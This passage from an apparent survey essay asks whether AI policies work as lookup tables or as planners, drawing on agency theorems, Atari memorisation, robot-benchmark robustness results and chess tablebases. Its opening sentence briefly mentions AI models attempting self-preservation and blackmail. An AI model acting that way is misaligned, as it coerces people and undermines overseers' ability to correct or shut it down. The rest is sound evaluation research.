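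This would explain why, in the author's experience, models tend to try one strategy after another and less often use the details of a failure to improve their plan. It would also explain why their attempts at self-preservation or blackmail look opportunistic rather than part of a larger scheme. The essay raises the possibility that training does all the optimizing, which is close to what Kenton and colleagues conclude about reinforcement learning.

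The essay concedes that reasoning in text is the weak point in its argument. A model can write out a long chain of thought, feeding each token back into its input, and so take far more sequential steps than a single pass allows. The author argues that this channel is narrow because each token carries only about ten bits. In the discussion, the author compares it to a row of copies of one person, who each hear what the previous copy said, think for about a second and add a word.

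Several readers accepted the description of the circuits but rejected what the essay infers from it. David Mannheim replied that human short-term memory is limited too, and that people also rely mostly on shallow heuristics. Another reader pointed out that the ten-bit figure leaves out most of the model's memory. A model can look back at the internal results it computed for earlier tokens, so a decision from an early layer remains available to later layers at every later position. This channel is limited because a model has only about a hundred layers, but it carries much more information than one token.

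Other replies discussed what small circuits can do in combination. One reader expects the circuits to be even shorter than the essay supposes, with each one's output determining which runs next, and thinks a large enough structure of them could be very agentic. Another compared this to the brain, where crude mechanisms produce each thought and the thoughts together achieve impressive things. A third noted that any program can be built from circuits as small as a single logic gate. A planner could therefore be made entirely of shallow circuits, so finding them in a model is no evidence that the model can't plan.

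A shallow circuit also doesn't have to be a stored answer. In the same discussion, readers brought up small networks that learn modular arithmetic, the kind of addition used on clocks. These networks calculate the answer with a shallow circuit, possibly in a network of only one layer. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that research into models' internal workings has made it increasingly hard to defend the view that they rely on superficial statistics. It adds that training a model to predict the next token tells us little about how the model does it.

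One commenter asked why training would produce tables and evolution would produce general intelligence. Evolution makes random changes and keeps those that help over a whole lifetime, so an ability that is useful in many situations has a large advantage. Training adjusts each weight to improve performance on particular examples, which favours abilities specific to those examples. A reply pointed out that evolution has mostly produced narrow intelligence and that the human brain is an outlier. Neither side offered an experiment, but the exchange implies that a maker has to select for success across many different sets of rules to get a policy that adapts. The search program on the grid doesn't do this, because it tests each script on only one map.

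### Rules changed in the prompt

If models were tables of familiar tasks, they should do badly when the rules of a familiar task change. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) makes this prediction, claiming that a model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains similar enough tasks. Its example is "chmess", a version of chess with altered rules. The paper predicts, without giving measurements, that a typical person might be somewhat better at chess than at chmess, while a typical model will be far better at chess because so much of its skill comes from imitation.

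The theory also makes an exception for rare tasks that break down into common ones. A request to multiply 132 by 832 and name the capital of Bolivia is rare, but each half is common. The swapped grid also breaks down into common tasks, finding the usual route and exchanging two letters. A model could therefore pass that test and still be bad at chmess, where a small change to the rules can undermine years of recorded strategy. Success or failure after one rule change is weak evidence of how a model will do after others.

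The 2026 measurements by Arghal and colleagues fit neither a pure table nor a pure planner. Shah wrote in 2018 that existing AI systems were particularly bad at generalizing to new situations. In the 2026 tests, GPT-OSS-20B handled reflected and rotated grids about as well as the originals, though its moves had the same effects as before. But it sometimes collected a key that no longer opened anything. Those runs look more like the state table, with an entry that made sense under the old rules left unchanged under the new ones.

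## How large a table must be to pass for an agent

The state table misses a moved target because it has no rows for that case, and they are easy to add. Each row of a wide table gives the move to make for one cell and one target. The four targets (5,5), (5,−5), (−5,5) and (−5,−5) need 35 rows each, or 140 in total. If the table receives the target's location before each run, as the planner does, it makes the same moves as the planner for all four. It also handles a push, as long as the piece lands in a cell that has a row for the current target.

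A wide table can pass causal agent discovery if its writer adds more rows. Its moves change with the target, so if the target counts as a mechanism, the experimenter draws an edge from the target to the policy. The experimenter then checks whether the response disappears when moves have no effect. In that case the planner presses "right" whatever the target is, but the 140-row table still picks moves toward each target and fails the check. A writer who foresees the check can add 140 rows for a map on which moves do nothing, each holding "right", and more rows of the same kind for runs in which no cell counts as the target. The procedure then draws the same graph for the table as for the planner and labels the table an agent.

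The table is still labelled an agent even though it would fail if left and right were swapped, because a single change of policy is enough to draw an edge. Kenton and colleagues' correctness theorem doesn't cover such a table, since it assumes the policy is optimal after every rule change. A table would need many more rows to meet that assumption.

The four targets are set by two yes-or-no choices, right or left and up or down. Whether to swap left and right is a third choice, and whether to swap up and down is a fourth. For k independent choices, the table needs 35 × 2ᵏ rows, which is 140 rows for two choices, 35,840 for ten and about 38 billion for thirty. The planner needs only the k answers and instructions for using them. A table covering every possible map of the 6 by 6 block would need more than 10²²⁵ rows, whereas the planner takes the current map as a list of 144 results and searches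 it for a route.

Russell and Norvig called the table-driven agent doomed partly because of the size of its table. The agent looks up everything it has observed so far, so the number of rows multiplies with every step. A chess player has roughly 35 legal moves in a typical position, so a game of 50 moves a side can unfold in about 35¹⁰⁰ ways, or 10¹⁵⁴. If a driving agent's only input were a camera taking 30 pictures a second, each with 640 by 480 pixels and 24 bits per pixel, the agent would receive about 800 billion bits in an hour. The number of possible hour-long videos, and so the number of rows, has about 240 billion digits.

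Adlam and colleagues make the same point about choosing whether to walk to work or take the bus, where a table would need an entry for every variation in weather, bus reliability, timing and goals. A table could fill the gaps by interpolation, using the stored cases closest to the new one. They expect this to fail where features of the environment interact in ways that the stored cases don't reveal. Interpolation already fails on the grid. If the target moves to (4,5), the closest target in the wide table is (5,5), and the piece moves there without entering (4,5).

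### The smallest table that fits the tests

*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post from a fellowship that Alex Altair ran, turns this growth into a test. An observer has a black box that maps strings to strings and seems to compute some function. No finite number of tests is enough on its own to rule out a table, because the table could hold exactly the cases tried. But a table has to grow to hold every case tried, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. An observer who knows the program's length can therefore rule out a table by collecting enough correct answers.

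The post counts a program as a table if it stores a representation of every input and output and searches the list for a match. The entries may be in a compressed code. The shortest possible list follows in five steps:

1. A table of N input-output pairs has 2N entries. Let nᵢ be the number of times that entry i appears, so the nᵢ add up to 2N.
2. Give entry i a codeword that is lᵢ bits long. The list then takes L = Σ nᵢ lᵢ bits.
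3. The program must be able to tell where one codeword ends and the next begins. By a result called the Kraft–McMillan inequality, any such code satisfies Σ 2^(−lᵢ) ≤ 1. If the sum is below 1, there is room to shorten some codeword, so the shortest list has a sum of exactly 1.
4. Minimizing L under this condition gives lᵢ = log₂(2N/nᵢ). Common entries get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords.
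5. The shortest list therefore takes L = Σ nᵢ log₂(2N/nᵢ) bits. This equals 2N times the entropy of the entries, which is the average number of bits needed to identify an entry picked at random.

The post's example is a function that adds a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If the observer avoids strings that already end in a thousand zeros, no output is also an input, and all 2N entries are different. The entropy is then log₂(2N) bits per entry, so with 512 tests the list has 1,024 entries of 10 bits each, or 10,240 bits in total. Any shorter program that passes all 512 tests is not a table. A real table would be longer, since it also needs code for searching and decompressing. Each further test adds about 23 bits to the minimum.

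Repeated outputs make a table easier to compress, so the post advises observers to choose inputs whose outputs differ from one another. The grid is unhelpful here because there are only four possible moves. The smallest sizes for three grid tables are:

| What the table covers | Rows | Smallest list |
|---|---|---|
| Target at (5,5) | 35 | 270 bits |
| Four targets | 140 | 1,501 bits |
| Every start and every target in the 6 by 6 block | 1,260 | About 17,500 bits |

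Suppose the planner's program is 500 characters long, or 4,000 bits. Correct answers to all 1,260 cases rule out a table, but correct answers for only one or four targets don't, because a table for those cases could be shorter than the planner.

But they don't show that the program plans. The rule "go sideways to the target's column, then up or down to the target" fits in a few lines and gives the right answer in all 1,260 cases, so it also passes as something other than a table. Yet it has the ordinary map built in, so it walks the wrong way when left and right are swapped. Program length can separate tables from compact rules, but it can't show whether a short program plans.

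Readers of the post questioned whether there is a clear line between tables and computation, since a program might simplify its input and then look up the result. The reply in the discussion uses the function (x mod N) + 2, where x mod N is the remainder after dividing x by N. A program could compute the remainder and look up the answer in a table of N rows. No row belongs to one particular x, so the program as a whole isn't a table, and it has captured something real about the function. Similarly, a program for the grid can store the 35 rows for (5,5) and handle the other three targets by reflecting the position, looking up a move and reflecting the move back. It needs a quarter of the wide table's rows because it uses the symmetry of the grid. Ruling out tables everywhere inside a program is harder, and the discussion concluded that the number of different outputs limits what tests can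 show.

Another reader objected that calculating a function is just a very good compression of its table. The reply was that two AI systems can do equally well in training, one by computing and one by looking answers up, and then respond differently to new inputs. The reader accepted this but thought that the choice between a table and an algorithm almost never matters as much as the choice of algorithm. The rule with the built-in map is evidence for this view, because it isn't a table but fails the swap just as a table does.

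Large systems easily meet the bound. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. A language model's frozen weights fix an answer to each prompt, but the model can't be storing those answers row by row.

### Environments that keep growing

The length bound requires access to the program. *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, by the mathematician Winter Cross, assumes that the policy has finite memory instead of using the program's length. The result comes from a fellowship at Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists a talk on it for February 2026.

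Cross considers a sequence of ever larger environments, each with its own goals. A policy's performance in an environment is the sum of its chances of success over every combination of starting state and goal. A policy's structure cannot be inferred from its performance in one environment, because a long enough table can come arbitrarily close to the best performance. Cross therefore looks at how fast performance grows as the environments get larger, and calls this robustness.

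The policy is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. It reads a string that encodes the goal and everything that has happened so far, one symbol at a time. Each internal state has an action attached to it, and the machine performs the action of the state it ends in. A table in this setting has finitely many rows and a default action for every input without a row. The argument runs as follows:

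1. A finite table mentions only finitely many combinations of start and goal.
2. For every other combination, the policy repeats the default action from beginning to end.
3. Its performance is therefore at most a constant, the number of combinations in the table, plus the performance of the default action on its own.
4. As the environments grow, the constant stops mattering, so the table's performance grows no faster than the default action's.
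5. A policy that outgrows every default action is therefore not a table, and at least two of its actions must each be the response to infinitely many inputs.
6. A machine with finitely many states can sort infinitely many strings under one action only by going round a loop. There must be such a loop for each of the two actions.

Square grids of increasing size illustrate the counting, although they don't meet the proof's assumption that nothing can leave a smaller environment for a larger one. Suppose a table covers all 1,260 combinations of start and target in the 6 by 6 block and presses R everywhere else. A 100 by 100 grid has 99,990,000 such combinations. Pressing R succeeds in 495,000 of them, where the target is further right in the same row. The table's entries raise the total to 496,170, about half a percent. The planner reaches the target every time if it has enough moves.

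Having two loops is a weak condition. Cross distinguishes loops by the action at which they end, so a ring of two states that alternates between "right" and "up" has both. One of Cross's examples, a policy that gives one action for strings ending in 0 and another for strings ending in 1, has the required loops but no goal, model or search. Cross calls having these loops "a long way" from what would make a policy an agent. The theorem also does not apply where a default action does well. In a corridor where every target lies to the right, "always right" succeeds every time, so no policy can do better.

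Cross wanted to take a step towards solving the agent-structure problem, which Dovetail's page calls a "pre-formal conjecture" that systems which behave like agents are probably also built like agents. In *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, Altair describes agent behaviour as making a system go somewhere other than where it would have gone by default, and as more agentic the more specific the target. The script behaves like an agent by that description, since the outcome score measures roughly the same thing. Any proof that structure follows from behaviour must therefore add a condition that small tables can't meet, such as limited length or growing environments. Cross reports a similar result for machines with a stack as extra memory, and suggests Turing machines as a next step. A further hope is to prove that stronger conditions force a policy to contain a world model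 or a search process.

### Policies that determine a map

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proved two theorems that come closer to that hope. They concern regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best any policy could achieve.

The earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), applies to a system that learns how its environment has changed, makes a single decision, and keeps its regret low after every change in a large family. For almost all such environments, the system's policy determines an approximate causal model of the environment. The model covers every variable that influences the utility, including those the system doesn't observe, and becomes exact as the regret falls to zero.

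A version of the mouse and cheese example shows how a policy can reveal a probability. Suppose the mouse only bets on which side the cheese is on, and the bet has no effect on the cheese. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The experimenter announces that, with probability r, somebody will put the cheese on the left regardless. Betting on the right is best as long as (1 − r) × 0.9 is more than 0.5, so a perfect bettor switches to the left when r passes 4/9. An observer who doesn't know the 0.9 can calculate it from the point where the mouse switches. The proof uses the same method for the whole network of causes, mixing interventions to find the mixtures at which the best decision changes.

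Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. The doctor can't relearn the job by experimenting on the patients, so to keep making good decisions, the doctor must know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

The later theorem is about changes of goal. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, consider a policy that receives a goal and the history so far and returns an action. The goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several sequences. The policy's chance of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the policy determines an estimate of P with an error of at most

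√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gets the estimate from the policy's choice between two ways to meet a goal. On the icy floor, the mouse ends up on its chosen side with probability 0.75. The policy can either press one button first and then land on the chosen side at most k times in the next 100 tries, or press another button first and land there more than k times. A perfect policy presses the second button when k is 74 or less and the first when k is 75 or more. Dividing the k at which it switches, 75, by the 100 tries gives the estimate of 0.75. The theorem assumes that every state is reachable from every other so that the mouse can repeat the tries.

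With n = 101 and no failures, the formula limits the error for this probability to about 0.06. For a move whose result is certain, P is 0 or 1 and the limit is zero. In a walled version of the grid, a policy that meets the condition for all goals of two or more steps would therefore determine the map exactly. Richens and colleagues prove separately that a policy that is good only at reaching states in a single step need not determine anything about the map.

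An experiment also tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The trained systems failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but their policies still yielded accurate models on average. The error shrank roughly as 1/√n as the systems learned to handle longer goals.

The two theorems correspond to the two rule changes on the grid, where moving the target changes the goal and swapping left and right changes the environment. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments requires more knowledge than coping with new goals. From a policy that reaches every target on the ordinary grid, one can work out what each move does there, but not necessarily what would happen if somebody interfered with the controls.

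Neither theorem excludes tables, because both treat the policy as a mapping from inputs to actions, however the system computes it. In the betting example, a table could have 101 rows, one for each value of r from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. The rows up to 0.44 would hold "right" and the rest "left". The table wouldn't include the probability that the cheese is on the right, but an observer could work out from the rows that it is between 0.893 and 0.909. Richens and colleagues prove only that the policy encodes a model, and they don't claim that the system uses the model for planning.

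The theorems don't apply to the state table for (5,5) because it ignores its goal, so it fails almost every goal it receives and doesn't meet their condition. A table that met the condition for all goals would have to be enormous. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, finds that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with n. Even with only two-step goals that offer at most two alternatives, a 6 by 6 block with four moves has on the order of 10¹⁷³ goals. But the proofs use far fewer. Richens and colleagues need only n goals to estimate a probability, so a table that covered just those goals would determine the model but be useless for nearly all others.

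Adlam and colleagues combine the theorems with the argument about size to conclude that a system that chooses well across a wide range of circumstances must model its environment as it runs. The theorems show only that the policy contains the information. The claim that the system computes with that information depends on how large a lookup table would otherwise have to be, so it is weakest in simple environments, where a small table is enough.

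Cifuentes extends the 2025 theorem to policies that choose at random, provided that δ is below one half. The limit is needed because a policy that tossed a coin between the two buttons would lose at most half of its chances and reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that the error falls faster, in proportion to log n / n, when goals offer only two alternatives.

The theorem holds in environments that the system can't fully observe, including, strangely, those where all states look the same. Cifuentes explains that the best policy for the goals in the proof moves mostly at random, and needs to know the probability only for its first move. The goals refer to the real states, so the policy can achieve one without any sign that it has. If the goals referred to observations instead, a system could be optimal without determining the environment behind them.

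### Credit for what simpler policies cannot do

Another use of program length is a measure of goal-directed intelligence, written g. Its starting point is that calling a policy goal-directed because it maximizes some utility function is an empty claim. Any policy maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly the moves it makes. The measure deals with this by charging for the utility function. A policy has at least g bits of goal-directed intelligence if there is a utility function and a prior, meaning a set of expectations about the environment, for which every policy that does at least as well satisfies

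length(policy) ≥ length(utility function) + cost(prior) + g.

The length of a policy or utility function is the length of the shortest program that produces it. The penalty for a prior is its distance from a standard prior that gives more weight to simple environments. A utility function that lists the policy's own moves is about as long as the policy, so it leaves g near zero. A policy scores highly when its goal has a short description and every policy that achieves the goal at least as well is long.

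The grid script's g is close to zero, compared with its outcome score of 12.02 bits. The script does as well as itself, so g can't exceed the script's length minus the other two terms. Its ten moves take 20 bits plus a constant that depends on the programming language. Naming the target cell takes about 7 of those bits, and the time limit and the prior use up most of the rest. The state table scores no higher, because "right until column 5, then up" is also a very short program.

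The planner scores low on the undisturbed grid too, because the script does equally well. It can score higher if the prior covers so many maps and targets that no script matches it, but its score can never exceed the length of its own short program. A version of the measure also counts computing time and memory, which suits harder problems such as chess. The rules of chess are short, but known programs that play it well are long, slow or take a lot of computation to produce.

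A complete chess table and a search program that makes identical moves get the same g, because g depends on the length of the shortest equally good policy, not on the program being observed. If the utility function and the prior are fixed, g is essentially Yudkowsky's score with the policy as the outcome and a baseline that draws short programs more often than long ones. The script loses its 12.02 bits because a random program is far more likely than random moves to produce five rights and five ups.

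### Whether an infinite table is a fair counterexample

*Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux* defends the view that what people care about in goal-directedness is a range of possible behaviours, some of them worrying for safety. A purely behavioural account must rate two systems that behave identically as equally goal-directed, whatever their internal workings. The usual objection uses lookup tables, as in Shah's two tic-tac-toe programs, which play alike until the rule changes.

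One response is to reject the case itself. On this view, nobody could build two generally intelligent systems that always behave identically unless both were doing basically the same thinking. The exception would be an infinite table, but reasoning about infinite objects tends to mislead people about finite ones. Similarly, a rocket engineer who uses the concept of length to make parts fit has no reason to look for a better one just because somebody objects that an engine and a door handle would have the same length if both travelled at the speed of light.

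People who give this response still care how systems work inside, because knowing this helps predict the systems' behavior. AlphaGo's full program searches through possible games, while one of its networks used alone does not. Their play may be hard to tell apart, but knowing which is which helps predict their moves in positions nobody has observed.

The row counts support this response for general systems but not for small tasks. A table with more than 10²²⁵ rows can't exist, and the one for an hour of driving would be far larger. But the smallest list for the four-target table takes 1,501 bits, which is fewer than 200 characters of text, and anyone could write the table in an afternoon. That table and the planner can in practice behave identically while working differently, until someone tries a change that the table's writer left out.

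## Real systems that succeed without adapting

Many working systems behave like the script or the state table. Some outperform systems that respond to what they observe, at least until something changes. For several of them, researchers have published scores from before and after the change.

### Memorised Atari games

The Arcade Learning Environment lets researchers test learning programs on games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. The console had no source of randomness and each game starts in the same state, so the same sequence of joystick moves always leads to the same result. A program can therefore get a high score by memorising a good sequence and ignoring the screen, as the script ignores its position.

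*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that does this, called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every history it has visited, meaning the full sequence of moves and screens so far. Since nothing is random, trying a move once at any point in the tree shows what that move will always lead to there. The Brute works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence so far, plays it, and occasionally makes a random move in case it leads to a better one. In an earlier comparison, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

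Machado and colleagues then added "sticky actions", which means that at every time step the game has a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. They gave the Brute 50 million frames with sticky actions and 50 million without, and did the same for DQN, a neural network that learns to estimate from the screen how many points each action will bring. The scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

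| Game | Brute, no sticky actions | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no sticky actions | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute outscored DQN in two of the five games. With them, the Brute lost at least 62% of its score in every game, while DQN never lost more than 11%.

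Machado and colleagues ran the Brute's search again with sticky actions on instead of replaying a fixed script, so it could look for sequences that suited the new conditions. The Brute probably failed because the same moves now led to many different histories, and it rarely returned to one it had already explored.

Sticky actions can distinguish a script from the other policies only if the task leaves room to recover, so they wouldn't separate the three policies on the grid. The script turns once, at (5,0), and if the game repeats "right" there, the piece overshoots and has no spare moves to get back. The state table and the planner turn at the same cell, so all three succeed 75% of the time, and no policy can do better. If the limit were 12 moves and the state table had rows for column 6, the table and the planner would succeed 89% of the time, and the script would still succeed 75% of the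 time.

They also don't expose a state table. A policy that stores the right response to every screen handles a repeated move the way the state table handles a push, so testing for adaptation requires changing the game. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents trained only on the original Atari games. Without further training, the agents play versions that simplify the game or merely change its colours. A reliable agent should do at least as well on these versions as on the originals.

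Evaluation practice has changed unevenly since 2017. Sticky actions have been on by default in the environment since version 0.5.0. According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 25% is the highest setting at which human testers noticed no lag in the controls. But the foundation also documents an older set of the games, labelled v4, with the setting at 0%. *Dopamine* (2018), a software framework for this kind of research, also has sticky actions on by default. In its tests, sticky actions usually lowered scores, but the stronger of two learning methods stayed ahead.

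*Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) follows the 2017 recommendations, while *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder* (2026) uses sticky actions in only some runs. An older safeguard, still common, starts each game with a random number of idle moves. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes that most implementations keep the original maximum of 30. Machado and colleagues warned that programs like the Brute still do well under this safeguard because everything after the start is deterministic. With 0 to 30 idle moves, there are only 31 possible starts, so 31 memorised sequences cover them all.

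Memorised sequences can also be used to train a policy that reacts. *Go-Explore* (2019) searches a deterministic version of the game Montezuma's Revenge for high-scoring sequences, then trains a network on them to make the behaviour robust. A run that trained on one sequence failed, but all five runs that trained on ten sequences succeeded.

### Walking without sensors

In *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) tested how well a robot can walk without feedback, which it would need to correct a stumble. Each joint follows a sine wave with its own amplitude, offset and phase, at one speed while the leg swings and another while it pushes. The formula doesn't use the robot's state, so one could compute the whole motion in advance. A search program tunes about a dozen parameters by testing them in simulation.

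The policy is a script, but the robot still uses feedback because a separate low-level controller measures the joints to turn the desired positions into motor forces. Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment because real robots usually come with one.

They compared the sine waves with several trained controllers on five simulated robots. The strongest was SAC, a reinforcement learning method with about 27,000 times as many adjustable numbers as the sine waves.

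| Simulated robot | SAC | Sine waves |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,514 | 1,235 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,538 | 2,400 |
| Hopper | 4,039 | 1,241 |
| Walker | 3,192 | 1,508 |
| Swimmer | 240 | 356 |

SAC was well ahead on four of the five. The researchers then disturbed the robots in two ways. In the first, they added noise to one sensor or made it fail, so that it gave only zeros or a large constant. SAC's performance fell rapidly, while the sine waves performed exactly as before. A version of SAC trained with noise on that sensor learned to ignore it, so the ordinary version had come to depend on a reading it didn't need.

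In the second test, Raffin and colleagues pushed the robots with a force of 5 newtons in random directions, about 50 times per run. This did lower the performance of the sine-wave policy. An open-loop policy can't recover from a fall, and they say feedback then becomes essential.

The most surprising result came from a real robot, a cat-sized quadruped with springs in its joints. Both controllers learned to walk in a simulation that left out the behaviour of the motors, and neither was trained on the real machine. SAC walked at 0.81 metres per second in simulation but only 0.04 on the robot, because it sent rapid, jerky commands that the motors couldn't follow. The sine-wave controller walked at 0.55 metres per second in simulation and 0.36 on the robot, the fastest walk anyone had recorded for that machine.

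Moving from the simulation to the robot changes the rules, since the same commands now have different effects. The script kept 65% of its speed without adapting, while the controller that used its sensors kept 5%. Smooth, regular motion happens to work under many slightly different sets of physical rules. Doing well after a rule change therefore doesn't prove adaptation either, unless the old policy would have failed under the new rules.

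### Robot arms that repeat learned movements

Robot arms can also run scripts. *DexArena* (2026), a benchmark for robot hands, replayed 4,112 successful demonstrations, repeating every action in order from the recorded initial state in the same version of the simulator. Of these, 3,222 (78%) succeeded again. Failures were more common in tasks with a lot of contact, where tiny differences grow. Replay is harder from a different starting position. In *LIBERO-Agent* (2026), replaying a successful trajectory from one run of a task did not solve another run of the same task.

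Some robots are useful despite this limitation. The system in *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day* (2025) handles many different tasks by replaying recorded movements, and it cannot detect errors once a movement has begun. It often failed at jobs such as folding fabric, which depend on how the material responds. Tasks with an object already in the gripper accounted for about a fifth of its failures, largely because the robot held the object differently than in the demonstration.

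Vision-language-action models are neural networks that produce movements from camera images and a written instruction, so unlike scripts, they could respond to both. The usual test is LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks such as picking up a bottle of salad dressing and putting it in a basket. The models train on demonstrations of the same tasks they are tested on, and the objects in the test have moved only slightly.

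In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) made larger changes. They tested OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which all succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard test.

When the researchers replaced the salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the salad dressing, the arm still closed at the spot where the dressing usually stood. Changing the instruction to "xxx" left the movement almost the same. When they moved the object by more than 0.2 of the benchmark's units, OpenVLA and π0 always failed, and π0.5 always failed after about 0.4. In one group of tasks with changed positions, π0.5 succeeded 38% of the time, while OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded.

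A stable score on the instruction test can mislead, because a model that ignores its instruction will pass any test that only rewords it. Zhou and colleagues call this robustness illusory, and it disappears when the new instruction requires a different task. The models could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but they failed when one instruction combined the two tasks.

In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a policy that clearly lacks the ability being tested. Their small network has no language component. Instead of reading the instruction, it uses the task's number to look up a stored code. It scored 99.0%, 100%, 98.8% and 92.4% on the four parts of LIBERO, within one percentage point of the best published result on three of them. They compare the test to a written driving exam. Good drivers pass it, but so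 can people who memorise the answers, so passing doesn't show that someone can drive.

They also object to tests like *LIBERO-PRO*. Large shifts put objects where the model never saw them in training, so a failure might show only that the model generalizes badly. To avoid this, they used another benchmark, CALVIN, whose test always places the blocks in the same positions, and drew new positions from the range used in training. With the new positions, a model called X-VLA completed an average of 3.14 out of five tasks in a row, down from 4.17. The loss is real but much smaller than a collapse to zero. Unfamiliar positions therefore probably explain part of the effect in *LIBERO-PRO*, although they can't explain why an arm reaches for a missing bottle.

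*LIBERO-VPro* (2026) examines in more detail what six models respond to. Three are vision-language-action models, including π0 and π0.5, and three are world-action models, which also learn to predict how the scene will develop and so look more like planners. The six succeed 92.5% to 98.8% of the time in normal runs, and 81% to 93% of the time when the target object is partly or completely hidden from the cameras. Hiding the gripper reduced success far more. So the models do use feedback, but more about the gripper than about the target object.

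The clearest result came from a test that moved the target and put a different object in its usual place. The best of the six, π0.5, fell from 97.2% to 22.25%, and OpenVLA-OFT fell from 97.0% to 4.25%. Predicting the future didn't help the three world-action models much, as they ended between 4.75% and 14.5%. Adding an object that only shared the target's colour made little difference.

Another test changed what the task required, for instance by closing a container that had always been open, so that the robot had to open it first. Success fell to between 37% and 46%. When the container's state stayed the same and only its appearance became ambiguous, the models still succeeded 71% to 95% of the time. Their vision was good enough, but they often didn't change their sequence of actions.

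The same pattern appeared on a physical arm. π0.5 succeeded in all ten normal trials of each of two tasks. When another object was in the target's usual place, it succeeded once in ten trials of one task and never in the other.

These models are somewhere between the script and the state table. They correct the hand's movement as they go, as the table does after a push, but often steer it towards a place they learned in training.

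### Chess endgames

Chess endgame tablebases come closest to a perfect state table. They record whether best play leads to a win, a draw or a loss for every possible position with a small number of pieces. Gomboc, Shelton and colleagues describe the stored values as exact in *Comparing Lossless Compression Methods for Chess Endgame Data*. A program looks up the position that each legal move would lead to and picks a move with the best result. Against any opponent, it never turns a won position into a draw or a loss, or a drawn position into a loss.

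The tables are very large. The Syzygy format, the most compact that Gomboc and colleagues compared, is also the slowest to consult. Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man made its free set for seven pieces, kings included, which revoof announced on the chess site Lichess in *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*. A reader in the Lichess discussion gave the number of positions as 423,836,835,667,331. The set for eight pieces is much harder to make. Kirill Kryukov reported in January 2026, in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion*, that the largest single combination of eight pieces has about 87 trillion positions. An estimate in *disk-based 8-piece TB generator*, a thread about software for making these tables, puts the largest compressed files at about 5 terabytes each.

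All of this work assumes the ordinary rules of chess. Suppose instead that a player who has no legal move but isn't in check loses rather than draws. With White's king on d6 and pawn on e7, Black's king on e8 and White to move, the ordinary result is a draw, because White must either abandon the pawn or play the king to e6, which leaves Black without a legal move. Under the new rule, moving the king to e6 wins at once. The table still lists every move as a draw, so a program that relies on it has no basis for choosing the winning move. Even a very simple search program with the new rule would find it.

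Most of the entries might still be right. A king and queen beat a lone king under either rule. Abolishing castling wouldn't change any values, because the tables don't cover positions where castling is still possible. How much a rule change damages a stored solution depends on whether the solution relied on that rule. To correct the wrong entries, somebody has to change the rule in the program that makes the tables and run it again, so the maker does the adapting, as with the search program that writes the script.

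### Passing one test and failing another

An overall robustness score hides such differences. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven robot models under 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, for a total of 93,800 runs. The models succeeded 79% to 97% of the time without disturbances and 40% to 63% of the time with them. The table shows how much of its undisturbed success rate each of four models kept.

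| Model | Disturbance it partly withstood | Disturbance that defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | Other changes to the instruction, such as rewording: 64–67% | Extra clauses added to the instruction: 0.4% |
| UniVLA | Image noise, brightness, camera shake: 58–65% | Motion blur: 2.3% |
| TBD-VLA | Motion blur at full strength: about 68% | No readings of the robot's own position: 0.5% |
| π0.5 | Changed brightness or shadows: 77% | Motion blur at full strength: 0.5% |

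A test using only blurred images would rank TBD-VLA far above π0.5. The ranking would reverse if the test only removed position readings, which barely affected π0.5. The sine waves of Raffin and colleagues would pass both tests because they use neither images nor position readings, but they would fail as soon as somebody pushed the robot.

The undisturbed score doesn't predict these differences well. GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeed in 95% of undisturbed runs, but with disturbances GR00T-N1.7 succeeds in 57% and AVA-VLA in 50%. Similarly, the most robust model in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), OpenPI, averaged 85% across six kinds of disturbance, although several others scored higher on the standard LIBERO test.

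An average across disturbances depends on the mix of disturbances, just as the average outcome score depended on the mix of targets. Chen and colleagues weight their 22 disturbances equally, and ten of them affect the camera images. They point out that someone whose robots have slow communication should look at a different part of the results. When every command was delayed by five steps, the seven models kept between 16% and 45% of their undisturbed success.

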